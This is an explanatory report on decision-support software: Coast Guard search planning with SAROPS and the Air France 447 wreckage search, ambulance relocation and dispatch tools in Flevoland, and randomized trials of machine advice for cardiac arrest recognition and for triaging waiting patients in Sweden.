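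The Coast Guard is also changing the rules around the software. Its *ALCOAST 037/26* (2026) gave mission coordinators more discretion over how urgently to treat a case. Staff no longer have to presume that someone is in distress because of how a call for help arrived. Shapiro (2026), in *Coast Guard begins modernizing search and rescue policy*, calls this part of the biggest overhaul of search policy in over three decades.

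### From a missing boat to a probability map

A planner starts with one or more scenarios, each a consistent account of what may have happened. For an overdue fishing boat, one scenario might be that it lost power on its way out, and another that it sank on the fishing grounds. The planner gives the scenarios weights that add up to 1. The program then simulates 2,500, 5,000 or 10,000 possible paths for each scenario.

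For a boat that was under way, the program picks points in the areas it probably passed through, joins them into a route and picks a random time for the trouble to start. The planner can mark places where trouble is up to ten times as likely, for example because of a storm. If the crew may have reached a life raft, the program simulates some paths for a raft and others for a person in the water, who drifts differently and is much harder to see.

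From that moment the object drifts. It moves at the speed of the current, but the wind pushes it more slowly and partly sideways. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, give the formula they used for a dead body. In a wind of W meters per second, its average downwind speed in centimeters per second is

1.17W + 10.2.

A wind of 10 meters per second pushes a body about 19 kilometers downwind in a day, in addition to any movement from the current.

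Because wind and current data are never exact, the program adds random errors to them. An error in one hour partly carries over to the next, with a correlation of one half. If the errors were independent from minute to minute, they would mostly cancel out, and the simulated paths would stay too close together.

Finally, the program adds up the probabilities of the paths that end in each map cell. If 300 of 10,000 equally likely paths end in a cell, its probability is 3 percent. The cell probabilities add up to 100 percent because the object can be in only one place, unlike those on a burn-probability map, where one fire can burn many cells.

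### Dividing the search effort

Bernard Koopman developed the theory behind the next step for the US Navy during the Second World War. The basic formula is

probability of success = probability of containment × probability of detection.

Containment is the chance that the object is in the search area, and detection is the chance of finding it if it is there. For a first estimate of detection, SAROPS uses

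probability of detection = 1 − e<sup>−C</sup>,

where C is the coverage, the area the searcher effectively sweeps divided by the size of the search area. The swept area is speed × time × sweep width. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Evaluating Search Effectiveness*, a presentation from the Office of Search and Rescue, defines sweep width as the width of a strip where the objects missed inside it equal the objects detected outside it.

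For example, a helicopter with a sweep width of half a nautical mile, flying at 80 knots for two hours, sweeps 80 square nautical miles. If it searches an area of that size, coverage is 1 and the chance of detection is 63 percent. Another two hours raises the chance to 86 percent. Returns diminish because the formula gives each small addition of effort the same chance of finding an object that earlier effort missed.

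Searching only the most likely area can therefore be a mistake. Suppose two areas are the same size, one with a 0.6 chance of containing a life raft and the other with a 0.4 chance. One unit of effort is enough for a coverage of 1 in either area.

| Plan | Effort in the likelier area | Effort in the other area | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search only the likelier area | 1.00 | 0 | 0.379 |
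| Split the effort evenly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.393 |
| Split it in proportion to the probabilities | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.403 |
| Best split | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.406 |

At the best split, a little more effort would be worth the same in both areas. If z is the effort in the likelier area, this means

0.6e<sup>−z</sup> = 0.4e<sup>−(1−z)</sup>,

which gives z ≈ 0.70. With less than about 0.41 units of effort in total, the planner should put all of it in the likelier area, because returns there would not fall far enough to make the other area worth searching.

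The best split finds the raft about once more in every 38 searches than searching only the likelier area, but only about once more in every 80 than an even split. An error in the probability map can easily outweigh the gain over an even split. If the two areas' true probabilities were reversed, the split chosen from the map would succeed only 36 percent of the time, while an even split would still succeed 39 percent of the time. The optimizer's usefulness therefore depends on how accurate the drift model and scenario weights are.

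Real aircraft can't spread their effort as freely as in this example. SAROPS gives each one a rectangle to search in evenly spaced parallel lines, and it keeps the rectangles from overlapping. It counts only 85 percent of an aircraft's time on scene as search time, which leaves the rest for maneuvering and checking sightings.

The program starts with the most likely cell and adds or removes a row or column until the estimated probability of success stops rising. It does this for each aircraft and vessel, then adjusts the rectangles using a more detailed estimate based on the actual search lines. When small adjustments no longer help, it moves one rectangle to a different place and tries again. It continues until the planner stops it or a time limit runs out. This method doesn't guarantee the best plan, but the small differences in the table suggest that a plan slightly different from the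 best one would usually have almost the same probability of success.

### When a search finds nothing

After an unsuccessful search, SAROPS multiplies the probability of each simulated path by the chance that the searchers would have missed an object on it. It then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

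If the planner in the example searched only the likelier area and found nothing, that area's probability would fall from 0.6 to 0.6 × e<sup>−1</sup>, or about 0.22, before rescaling, while the other area's would stay at 0.4. After rescaling, the probabilities would be 36 and 64 percent, so most of the next effort should go to the unsearched area. If the planner had used the best split and found nothing, each area would have a probability of 50 percent.

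The update depends on knowing how much a search would have missed. The Coast Guard's presentation says this requires measurements for every combination of sensor, object and weather, and that the usual way of collecting them is "exceptionally resource intensive". It also says no adequate method yet exists for evaluating object-detection AI for search planning. Such software might find more survivors than a human lookout, but without a measured sweep width the planner can't tell how thoroughly it has covered an area.

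### The search for Air France Flight 447

The most detailed account of these calculations in a real search concerns wreckage, not survivors. Air France Flight 447 disappeared over the Atlantic on June 1, 2009, with 228 people aboard. The French accident investigation agency, the BEA, determined that the plane must have crashed within 40 nautical miles of its last known position, but four searches failed to locate the wreck:

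- Aircraft and ships looked for survivors and debris, and found the first debris only on the sixth day.
- Two ships spent a month listening for the acoustic beacons on the flight recorders.
- A ship used sonar to survey an area south of the last known position.
- In 2010 other sonar teams searched a rectangle that oceanographers had drawn by tracing bodies and debris backward through the estimated currents, and then areas to its south and west. The oceanographers had given the rectangle a 95 percent chance of containing the wreck.

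In July 2010 the BEA asked Stone and colleagues for a probability map, which they computed with a modified version of SAROPS. They combined three starting maps. The first, weighted 35 percent, treated every point in the 40-mile circle as equally likely. The second, also weighted 35 percent, concentrated probability near the last known position, because planes in nine earlier accidents had come down within 20 miles of where their emergencies began. The third came from tracing recovered bodies backward through the winds and currents. They gave it only 30 percent because the currents were so uncertain.

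The researchers then lowered the probability assigned to the places already searched. They assumed a 90 percent chance of detection for sonar and 77 percent for the beacon search, where the lower figure allowed for the possibility that the crash had destroyed the beacons. An area where the ships had listened therefore kept 23 percent of its probability before rescaling. The researchers still doubted the beacons, so they produced a second map that assumed neither had worked.

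In April 2011, after one week of searching, a team found the wreck about 14,000 feet down. It was in a high-probability area of the second map, where the ships had already listened for the beacons. The BEA later tested a recovered beacon with a fully charged battery, and it made no sound.

The doubts were reasonable, because the researchers' own figures imply a 16 percent chance that the crash had destroyed both beacons and a 7 percent chance that the ships would miss a working one. If the wreck was in the area where the ships had listened, the probability that broken beacons explained the silence was therefore 16/23, or about 70 percent. Stone and colleagues acknowledge that they should have calculated the beacons' condition and the wreck's location together instead of drawing separate maps.

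Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, points out that the searchers would not have found the wreck if they had ruled out the area covered by the beacon search, as a planner who simply crosses off searched areas would have done.

Stone and colleagues claim that planning the 2010 search without Bayesian methods delayed the discovery by up to a year. This is plausible, but it rests on one search and comes from the people who made the successful map. They provided only the map, and the BEA did not ask them how to allocate the ships' time. The case is good evidence for combining scenarios and updating them after failed searches, but it does not test the part of SAROPS that chooses search rectangles.

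### Evidence from Coast Guard searches

There is less evidence about the searches the Coast Guard built the system for. Metron's *An Overboard Long Island Lobsterman* credits SAROPS with leading rescuers to a fisherman who had spent almost 12 hours in the water. One rescue can't show how often the system succeeds or whether the older methods would also have found him. Kratzke and colleagues describe the calculations in detail but give no success rates.

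The drift model needs its own test, because the outcome of a search doesn't reliably show whether the map was good. Researchers have measured how wind moves different objects at sea, and Stone and colleagues got their formula for a body from such measurements. But an accurate wind formula is not enough if the current data are wrong. In the Air France case, drift calculations based on estimated currents produced a 95 percent zone that missed the wreck. That was a severe test, since the first bodies and debris had drifted for more than five days and the analysts had to work backward.

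To test SAROPS for ordinary rescues, the Coast Guard could release drifting dummies with trackers and run the software without the tracking data. If its probability map is well calibrated, an area with a 50 percent chance of containing a dummy should contain it about half the time. Records of successful rescues are less suitable for this test, because crews are more likely to find people in areas they searched because of SAROPS. A person who drifted outside the map might never be found, and so would be missing from those records.

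The evidence is also more about whether planners use the software than whether they follow its recommendations. A planner has to run SAROPS but might move a search rectangle because of local knowledge, or a mission coordinator might override the plan. As with WFDSS, planners could write down their own proposal before they see the software's. The Coast Guard could then calculate the probability of success for both on the same map.

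### Search on land

Searchers on land reportedly use formal search theory much less, although Koopman's formulas apply there too. In the United States, county sheriffs, park rangers and state agencies run most land searches, often with volunteers. Many planners divide the map into segments, ask experienced searchers how likely the missing person is to be in each one, and consult statistics on how far lost hikers or children tend to travel. But they often rely on a team's impression of how thoroughly it searched instead of calculating the probability of detection from a sweep width.

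Overestimating the chance of detection can mislead the next team. Ten searchers who each walk 5 kilometers with a sweep width of 40 meters cover 2 square kilometers. If their segment is that size, coverage is 1 and the chance of detection is 63 percent. Suppose the segment had a 60 percent chance of containing the missing person and the team, having found nothing, reports 90 percent detection. The planner would reduce the segment's probability to 13 percent instead of 36 percent and might not send anyone back.

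The calculation is also harder on land. A lost hiker can turn around, hide or follow a stream, so wind and current data can't predict where the hiker will go. Visibility can change within a few steps from meadow to thicket, so a sweep width measured in one place may be wrong in the next. These difficulties explain some of the difference, but planners at sea also work with uncertain scenarios and sensors whose performance is poorly measured.

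### Why optimized search planning became routine

One proposed explanation, that everyone agrees on the objective, can't be enough, because land searchers also agree that they want to find the missing person. Agreement does spare search planners from having to weigh homes against habitat, as wildfire managers do, or take crews from one district to give to another.

Even at sea, maximizing the chance of detection is not quite the same as saving lives. Suppose an aircraft can search only one of two areas each day, and the survivor is equally likely to be in a raft in the first area or in the water in the second. A day's search has a coverage of 1 for the raft but only 0.5 for a person in the water, who will not survive until the next day. Searching the first area gives the better chance of detection today, but searching the second area today and the first tomorrow gives the better chance of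 finding the survivor alive.

| Plan | Chance of finding the survivor alive today | Chance over two days |
|---|---|---|
| Raft area on both days | 32% | 43% |
| Swimmer's area first, then raft area | 20% | 51% |

SAROPS maximizes the chance that the next search succeeds, so it would recommend searching the raft area today. It can estimate survival times from the water temperature, but the planner has to notice that the swimmer's area should come first.

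Training is another likely reason. The Coast Guard has a search and rescue school, and its rules require both watchstanders and mission coordinators to practice drift scenarios every quarter. The person who approves a plan therefore knows how the software produced it, whereas an administrator relying on a WFDSS "driver" may not. But planners may get less practice than the formal rules suggest. In December 2024 the Coast Guard waived requirements for keeping skills current, and the 2026 notice that reinstated them gave staff until September 30, 2026, to meet them.

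The mandate increased use, since planners can no longer choose paper worksheets for ordinary work. But a mandate alone does not ensure that a tool influences decisions. WFDSS is also mandatory, and many managers complete it after they have settled on a plan. A Coast Guard planner has much less reason to settle on a plan first, because a crew can't start an offshore search without an area to fly to, and few people can work out in their heads where hours of shifting wind and current have carried a raft.

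SAROPS also relies less on its users' ability to judge probabilities. In the wildfire experiments, managers barely distinguished between a 25 and a 75 percent chance that a fire would reach homes. SAROPS calculates how much more effort to spend on an area with a 60 percent chance of containing the search target than on one with a 40 percent chance, so the planner doesn't have to. But the planner still supplies the scenario weights, and someone who is too sure of one scenario can produce a probability map concentrated on the wrong area.

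Land search lacks several of these advantages: a single agency with a mandate, planners who practice regularly on the same software, and a physical model of how the missing person moves. Because all three are missing, comparing land and sea search can't show which one matters most. A state could learn more by giving some of its land search teams the training and software without requiring them to use either. If they kept using the software, a mandate would be less important than it appears at sea.

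## Moving and assigning ambulances

An ambulance dispatcher has to respond to current calls while also protecting people who haven't called yet. Sending an ambulance to a patient leaves its area with less cover, which the dispatcher can partly restore by moving another ambulance there. Software can help decide where free ambulances should wait and which one should go to each call.

Many services send every ambulance back to a fixed home base after each call rather than choosing where to send it. *An Efficient Heuristic for Real-Time Ambulance Redeployment* (Jagtenberg, Bhulai and van der Mei, 2015) cites surveys of North American operators in which the share that moved ambulances according to need rose from 23 percent in 2001 to 37 percent in 2009. Local rules also limit what software can recommend. *The effect of ambulance relocations on the performance of ambulance service providers* (van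 Barneveld, Bhulai and van der Mei, 2016) reports that Vienna does not allow dispatchers to move empty ambulances, crews in Montreal can wait on street corners, and Dutch crews must wait at a base station.

### How much a second ambulance adds

Suppose each ambulance is busy a fraction q of the time, and k ambulances are based close enough to reach a place within the time limit. If they are busy independently of one another, the chance that all of them are busy is q<sup>k</sup>, so the chance that at least one is free is 1 − q<sup>k</sup>. The k-th ambulance therefore adds

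(1 − q<sup>k</sup>) − (1 − q<sup>k−1</sup>) = (1 − q)q<sup>k−1</sup>.

With q = 0.3, the first ambulance adds 0.70, the second 0.21 and the third 0.063. Adding these figures and multiplying by the place's share of all calls gives its expected coverage, the share of all calls that come from there and can be reached in time by a free ambulance. Daskin introduced this measure in 1983 for choosing permanent bases.

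Jagtenberg and colleagues turned it into a relocation rule. When an ambulance becomes free, the software checks each base. It counts the free ambulances already within reach of each place or heading there, calculates how much one more would add, and recommends the base with the largest total gain.

Suppose a region has a city, a town and a village, too far apart for an ambulance in one to reach the others in time. The city has one free ambulance, the town and village have none, and another ambulance has just finished a call.

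| Base | Share of calls | Free ambulances there | Gain from one more |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 70% | 1 | 0.70 × 0.21 = 0.147 |
| Town | 20% | 0 | 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.140 |
| Village | 10% | 0 | 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.070 |

The rule sends the ambulance to the city because the city's only ambulance could soon be called away, leaving 70 percent of the demand uncovered. A dispatcher might well find this strange, since the town and the village have no cover. If the city already had two ambulances, a third would add only 0.044, and the rule would send it to the town instead.

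Jagtenberg and colleagues also tried the more obvious rule of sending each ambulance to the largest uncovered area. It hardly improved on fixed home bases and was sometimes worse, because it accounts only for the next call, not the coverage left afterward. In their simulation of a large Dutch region, the expected-coverage rule reduced late arrivals from 9.5 to 7.8 percent.

The rule's assumptions can change its choice, though. In the example, the city comes first only if q is above 2/7 (about 0.29), so the town should come first in a quieter period. Ambulances are also not busy independently of one another, since one motorway crash can occupy several. And because the rule maximizes the number of calls reached on time, it may leave the village without cover for long periods, which a local government might consider unfair.

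### Two policies in a working dispatch center

The Dutch province of Flevoland has nearly 400,000 people, about half of them in the city of Almere and most of the rest in five other towns, each of which, like Almere, has one ambulance base. Dutch law requires an ambulance to reach 95 percent of the most urgent calls within 15 minutes of the dispatch center answering. *Ambulance Dispatch Center Pilots Proactive Relocation Policies to Enhance Effectiveness* (Van Buuren, Jagtenberg and colleagues, 2018) describes a 12-week trial of two relocation policies in Flevoland in autumn 2015. Each workstation got an extra screen, and an arrow on a map showed which ambulance to move and where (Aris, 2017, *Flevoland verkort aanrijtijd ambulances*).

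The first policy was the expected-coverage rule, with q set at 0.3. The second, the penalty heuristic, estimates how long the quickest ambulance would take to reach each place. It can count an ambulance that is still handing over a patient at a hospital, after adding whatever remains of a 10-minute handover. If d<sub>i</sub> is the share of calls from place i, t<sub>i</sub> is the quickest response time and f converts that time into a penalty, the policy looks for the arrangement of ambulances with the smallest total of

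d<sub>i</sub> f(t<sub>i</sub>)

over all places. It then finds the fastest way to move the ambulances into that arrangement. Only the quickest ambulance counts for each place, so a second one in the city adds nothing until the first is busy. In the example above, this policy would choose the town or the village. It therefore gives rural areas more ambulances than the first policy does.

Neither policy was ready for use in a real dispatch center. Under the original expected-coverage rule, every ambulance that finished a call received an instruction. In Flevoland, each shift already had a default base, and entering a relocation took the dispatcher time. The researchers therefore made the software propose a move only when an ambulance should go somewhere other than its default base.

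The original rule moved ambulances only as they became free, so crews made no more trips than they would with fixed bases. The service's managers also wanted proposals at other moments, such as the start of a shift or just after a dispatch, so the revised software recalculated more often. It could respond sooner to a gap in coverage, but it could also disturb a crew already settled at a base.

Some rural crews may sleep during night shifts. While they slept, the software did not relocate them or send other ambulances to their bases. It could also split a long move between two ambulances. If one ambulance was 30 minutes from a base that needed cover and another was waiting halfway, the second could go to the base while the first took its place, so each move would take 15 minutes. Dispatchers and managers limited these chains to two ambulances and to cases where they saved at least 10 minutes.

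After six weeks, the researchers corrected the software so that it ignored ambulances returning from hospitals outside the region until they were within a 20-minute drive of a base in the region.

### What changed during the pilot

Van Buuren and colleagues tested each policy twice, for three weeks at a time. They left out the weeks in between, when they were changing the software. The table compares the four stages with a three-week average for 2015 before the pilot.

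| Period | Urgent calls reached within 15 minutes | Urgent calls | Relocations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pilot | 94.4% | 579 | 422 |
| 1: expected coverage | 97.2% | 596 | 480 |
| 2: penalty heuristic | 97.3% | 619 | 353 |
| 3: expected coverage, revised | 96.0% | 668 | 360 |
| 4: penalty heuristic, revised | 96.8% | 682 | 328 |

At the earlier rate, ambulances would have been late to about 144 of the pilot's 2,565 urgent calls, but they were late to about 82. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the improvement, which came despite an increase in urgent calls.

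Relocations rose in the first stage, when dispatchers followed every proposal, and crews complained that there were too many. The researchers and managers then set a minimum gain that a move had to offer before the software would propose it. Relocations fell by about a quarter in the next stage with no loss of punctuality. The policy changed at the same time, so it's unclear from the figures how much of the reduction came from the minimum gain.

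Van Buuren and colleagues attribute the slightly worse results in the last two stages to more calls and fewer relocations. The increase in calls is a plausible reason, but the drop in relocations is a weaker one, because stage 2 had the best result of any stage with fewer relocations than stage 3.

### Whether the software caused the improvement

The pilot had no control group. It compared autumn with the earlier months of the same year, so a seasonal difference in traffic or in the location of calls could account for some of the change. Van Buuren and colleagues report that the service made no other policy or operational changes in 2015, but this doesn't rule out a seasonal effect. Crews were also on strike during the last three stages. The researchers say the strike delayed their data by several months, but it might have affected the work as well.

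Another problem is that the dispatchers received more than relocation advice. The new screen also showed every available ambulance on one map. Before, dispatchers sometimes couldn't tell where an ambulance was or what it was doing. They also knew that researchers were watching. The map without the arrows might have produced part of the improvement, but the pilot can't show how much.

The annual figures are weaker evidence for the software than the weekly ones. Flevoland first met the 95 percent standard in 2015, but its punctuality had already risen from 92 percent in 2010 to 94 percent in 2014, so the software may only have helped it meet the standard sooner. The urgent calls covered by the standard also fell by about 7 percent in 2015, from 11,006 to 10,288. The head of the dispatch center wrote that the service had met the target despite significant growth in calls, but that growth was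 in total calls, which rose by about 3 percent.

Ambulancezorg Nederland's *Facts & figures ambulancezorg 2015* (2017), from the national association of ambulance services, gives 93.5 percent as the national result for the pilot year. Flevoland did better, but we can't tell from a yearly average whether other regions also improved that autumn. Weekly figures from neighboring regions would have been a useful comparison.

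The service could have learned more by randomly choosing which days dispatchers saw arrows and which days they saw only the map. About six weeks' worth of each would have given it a good chance of detecting an improvement as large as the one it saw. It would have needed somewhat longer if late arrivals cluster on busy days. Dispatchers would have remembered some of the software's suggestions on days without arrows, so the measured difference would have been smaller than the true effect.

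The pilot is still better evidence than most of the wildfire studies. It measured what happened to real calls, and the improvement appeared with both policies and in all four stages. The system as a whole probably helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

### How dispatchers and crews responded

Some dispatchers disliked the idea at first because they expected the software to control how they worked. By the end they rated their experience as very good. They made the final decision on every move, although the service required them to follow the proposals unless they had information that wasn't in the software, such as a planned patient transfer that would soon need an ambulance.

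Dispatchers often knew about constraints that the software left out. Dutch law limits how many hours crews can work during 16-hour and 24-hour shifts, and the software ignored those limits. It also did not ensure that an ambulance would be back at its home base when the shift ended. Dispatchers solved the second problem by sending another ambulance from the same base, with a crew that had more time left, and crews' overtime did not increase.

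Dispatchers said the proposals often matched their own ideas. When a proposal went against their intuition, they tried it and agreed it was better. That is encouraging, but their agreement may show that the proposals seemed sensible rather than that they worked. Dispatchers rarely see the benefit of a single relocation, because it depends on whether someone in the newly covered area calls before the next one.

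The dispatchers also had little guidance to give up. Their previous guide was a small table that gave positions for only the first five of the 13 ambulances available during the day. They placed the rest by judgment, which varied from one dispatcher to another.

Crews had more reason to object. Van Barneveld and colleagues explain that crews prefer to spend a shift at a base and especially dislike leaving one to wait at another. Too much driving could also bring criticism from a workplace safety organization. Some services pay crews partly by how long they are busy, so relocations at night can cost money. The minimum gain was meant to address these concerns. After it took effect, relocations were so rare that crews sometimes asked whether the pilot had ended early.

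Other researchers have included the crews' interests in the model itself. *The dynamic redeployment coverage location model* minimizes the number of ambulances and also the number of relocations, because frequent moves can tire crews. In *Real-time ambulance redeployment approach to improve service coverage*, Enayati, Mayorga and colleagues (2017) limit each crew's workload and try to distribute it fairly. Requiring a minimum gain for each move is simpler, and a manager can adjust the minimum after a complaint, but the same crew can still get most of the moves.

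### Why the service kept the tool

The head of the dispatch center said it kept the software because dispatchers had gained confidence in it and the service had met its target throughout the pilot. The software was also useful when several emergencies happened at once. Moving an ambulance is most valuable then, but dispatchers have to pass medical information to crews and have little time to think about empty bases. The software also gave managers a consistent policy that they could change for everyone at once.

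The service was still using the software ten years later. GGD Flevoland's *Dynamisch Ambulance Management Systeem* (2025), a procurement notice, records a 48-month contract from April 2025 with Stokhos, a company that two of the pilot's researchers co-founded. The service had asked the market for alternatives in 2021 and 2024 and found no comparable Dutch-language product already in use. Computable, a Dutch technology publication, reports that ambulance services in Utrecht and in Gooi and Vechtstreek have also used the software. This is strong evidence of adoption, though a service with no comparable alternative might renew its contract even if the tool had become less useful.

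Punctuality later fell below the target. RAV Flevoland en Gooi en Vechtstreek's *Jaarverslag 2024* (2025) reports two levels of urgency separately, because the service added a category in March 2024 for immediate threats to life such as choking. Ambulances in Flevoland reached 95.3 percent of those calls within 15 minutes, but only 92.8 percent of the much larger group at the next level of urgency. The two groups together had about 17,300 calls, compared with 10,288 urgent calls in 2015. That growth could easily outweigh the benefit of better positioning, so the decline doesn't show that the software had stopped working.

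### Choosing which ambulance to send

The usual rule for assigning ambulances is to send the closest free one. *Modeling IN out-of-hospital emergency medical services*, a 2026 review, describes this rule as intuitive and widespread among ambulance services and researchers. But it can leave a town unprotected if the closest ambulance is the only one covering it.

Expected coverage measures that loss. Suppose someone with a broken wrist calls from the edge of the town in the earlier example. The town's only ambulance could arrive in 6 minutes, and one of three free ambulances in the city could arrive in 20. Sending the town's ambulance would reduce coverage by 0.140, and sending one of the city's would reduce it by 0.044. A dispatcher might reasonably ask this patient to wait 14 minutes longer, but should send the closest ambulance to someone in cardiac arrest. *Policies for the Operation of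 an Ambulance Fleet under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a method that considers how each dispatch affects the service's readiness for later emergencies.

A dispatcher who follows such a method must accept a visible delay for one patient to protect people who may never call. Some dispatchers already make this choice themselves. Hill, Lederman and colleagues (2026), in *Stewarding scarce response capacity*, interviewed 13 Swedish dispatchers about shifts when ambulances were scarce, and one said that at the worst moments there were none to send. The dispatchers described delaying less urgent patients to keep ambulances available for life-threatening calls, and deciding whether to send an ambulance on a 30-minute drive or wait for a nearer one that would soon be free.

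*Between Compliance and Complexity* (2026), a study from Ben-Gurion University in Israel, analyzed how dispatchers used a system that automatically assigns ambulances to medical emergencies. Dispatchers tended to let the system handle simple events and to choose the ambulances themselves for complex ones, although a major reason for introducing such systems is to help with difficult cases.

This pattern can be hard to see in an average. Suppose dispatchers accept 95 percent of recommendations for 900 simple events and 40 percent for 100 complex ones. Overall compliance is 89.5 percent, which looks excellent, but dispatchers reject most of the recommendations for complex events, where a mistake is most likely.

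The study's conclusion emphasizes trust and the system's transparency. Both are likely reasons for dispatchers to take over, but they would also be right to do so if the system handled complex events badly. To test this, researchers would need to compare the dispatchers' choices with the system's on the same events. "Complex" can also mean many things. Wong, Hayes and Moore's *What Makes Emergency Ambulance Command and Control Complex?* uses a list of 38 factors from an earlier study of New Zealand dispatchers. An event with several casualties may need calculations that software does well, but a caller who is frightened of someone in the room needs a person to listen.

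Complexity is also different from workload. Twenty simple calls can overwhelm a dispatcher who could easily handle any one of them. The Flevoland dispatchers valued help when they were busy, but could still prefer to make the hardest individual decisions themselves.

### What an override can mean

At best, dispatchers override the software because they have information it lacks. The Swedish dispatchers liked automation for its speed but did not want it to send ambulances immediately to calls about suicide, assault or psychiatric illness. In Flevoland, a common reason for overrides was that a shift was about to end. The remedy in such cases is to give the software the missing information or leave the decision to the dispatcher.

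A dispatcher may also override a recommendation out of habit, sending ambulances where they have always gone, or out of distrust after an earlier recommendation looked foolish. Or the dispatcher may agree that the move would improve coverage but want to spare a crew that has already moved three times. In that last case, the dispatcher disagrees with the software's objective, so training the dispatcher to trust the software would be the wrong response.

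Ordinary dispatch records show only which ambulance went where. To tell these explanations apart, a service would have to save the recommendation, what was on the screen at the time, the dispatcher's decision and a brief reason for it.

| Explanation | Pattern to look for in the records | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Different dispatchers override in the same circumstances, and later records confirm the reason | Add the information, or leave these cases to people |
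| Habit | Choices follow the old rule even when circumstances change | Practice on cases where the old rule does badly |
| Distrust | Overrides of all kinds rise after a conspicuous error | Correct the error and explain the recommendations |
| Burden on crews | Overrides rise with a crew's earlier moves or near the end of its shift | Change the objective or add a limit |

The stated reason is not enough, because a busy dispatcher will pick whichever option is quickest to enter, and few people will choose "habit". *Improving Ambulance Dispatching with Machine Learning and Simulation* looked for patterns without asking dispatchers. It fitted a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to a Dutch region's records to learn how dispatchers actually chose ambulances. It then simulated changes to those choices, including reassigning ambulances after the first dispatch. In the simulation, the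 changes raised punctuality for highly urgent calls by 0.77 percentage points, the same gain as adding seven ambulance shifts a week.

Comparing response times after accepted and overridden recommendations would mislead in the same way as the raw data on fire crews, because dispatchers may override mainly on difficult calls. A fairer method is to estimate, for each override, how long the recommended ambulance would have taken to reach the patient from its position at the time. For relocations, the service would also have to simulate the calls that followed, because moving an ambulance helps later patients.

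Errors in the software's travel times can distort even that comparison, which also leaves out what a dispatcher learned by listening to a caller. Random assignment avoids both problems, but researchers have rarely used it to study dispatching. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, a 2026 review, found five studies of AI support for dispatch decisions, only one of which was a randomized trial. Trials of advice on how urgent a call is belong with the other controlled tests of machine advice.

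## Controlled tests of machine advice under time pressure

The Flevoland pilot could not separate the software's effect from the season's, because all the dispatchers got its advice at the same time. A randomized trial avoids this problem by giving advice in randomly chosen cases. Researchers have run such trials on two dispatch decisions: recognizing a cardiac arrest during a call, and choosing which waiting patient gets the next ambulance. Others have used simulated tasks, where they can give people wrong advice without endangering anyone.

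### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

Chest compressions from a bystander can save someone whose heart has stopped, so the dispatcher has to recognize cardiac arrest from the caller's description and explain what to do. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested software that listened to emergency calls in Copenhagen between September 2018 and December 2019. Every second, it estimated the probability of a cardiac arrest from the conversation so far. Once the probability passed a threshold, a random number determined whether the dispatcher saw an alert or the software only recorded it. The dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, could ignore the alerts.

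The software processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 concerned a confirmed cardiac arrest. It detected 85.0 percent of these, while dispatchers recognized 77.5 percent. But it raised false alarms on 2.6 percent of the other calls, compared with 0.4 percent for dispatchers. Because cardiac arrests are rare, even a rate of 2.6 percent made most of the software's alerts false. The table applies these rates to 10,000 calls, about 66 of which would concern a cardiac arrest.

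| | Arrests recognized | False alarms | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 56 | 258 | 18% |
| Dispatchers | 51 | 40 | 56% |

The researchers compared 654 calls in which the software had correctly detected a cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognized 93.1 percent of the arrests when they could see the alert and 90.5 percent when they couldn't, a difference that chance could easily explain. They weren't much faster either, recognizing the arrest an average of 20 seconds after a visible alert and 22 seconds after a hidden one.

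The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Its sample size was set to detect an improvement of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognized 90.5 percent of these arrests, so even perfect compliance with the alerts could have added only 9.5 points. By a rough calculation, the true effect could be anywhere from 2 points worse to 7 points better. The reaction times are stronger evidence that the alerts changed little.

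If dispatchers had followed every alert, they would have recognized 54 more cardiac arrests across the two groups. They would also have sent 1,519 more full emergency responses to people whose hearts had not stopped, or about 28 for each additional arrest recognized. That might be worthwhile, since the extra responses would have increased ambulance dispatches by only 2.7 percent. But during a call, a dispatcher saw only an alert, and more than four out of five alerts were wrong. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* adds that the software did not explain its predictions.

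Blomberg and colleagues recommended more training for dispatchers and fewer false alerts. A newer model would probably be more accurate, but cardiac arrests are so rare that false alerts can outnumber correct ones even when the false-alarm rate is low. For half the alerts to be correct at the same detection rate, false alarms would have to fall from 2.6 percent of calls that don't involve a cardiac arrest to about 0.6 percent.

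### Choosing between waiting patients in Sweden

A later trial tested advice on a different decision and found that dispatchers used it. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which took place in two Swedish regions between February 2021 and December 2024. It applied when an ambulance became free and at least two low-priority patients were waiting. The dispatcher selected the patients on the screen and pressed a button to compare them.

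In a random half of these comparisons, a program called openTriage marked the patient at highest risk, in red if its confidence was high and in orange if it was low. In the other half, it calculated the risks but hid them. Either way, the dispatcher talked to the nurses who had taken the calls, then decided whom to help first. According to the trial's registration, as copied in Veeva's *machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, staff were encouraged but not required to follow the program's ranking.

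The researchers judged each decision by the patients' vital signs, usually the first set the ambulance crew recorded. A decision counted as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest or joint-highest National Early Warning Score, a standard measure of how ill someone is.

| Way of choosing | Agreement with the program | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Not reported | 55.7% |
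| Dispatchers, advice hidden | 54.0% | 62.5% |
| Dispatchers, advice shown | 80.9% | 68.3% |
| Following every recommendation | 100% | 72.2% |

With the advice, dispatchers beat random choice by 12.6 percentage points, compared with 6.8 without it. The improvement was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), and Spangler and colleagues warn that using a different random seed to fill in missing data could move the p-value to either side of the usual 0.05 threshold. They had planned to study 1,500 comparisons but stopped at 1,245 because one of them needed the results for a doctoral thesis.

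When the program's recommendation was hidden, dispatchers chose the same patient as the program 54 percent of the time. Seeing the advice so changed about 27 decisions in every 100, and about six more in every 100 were correct as a result.

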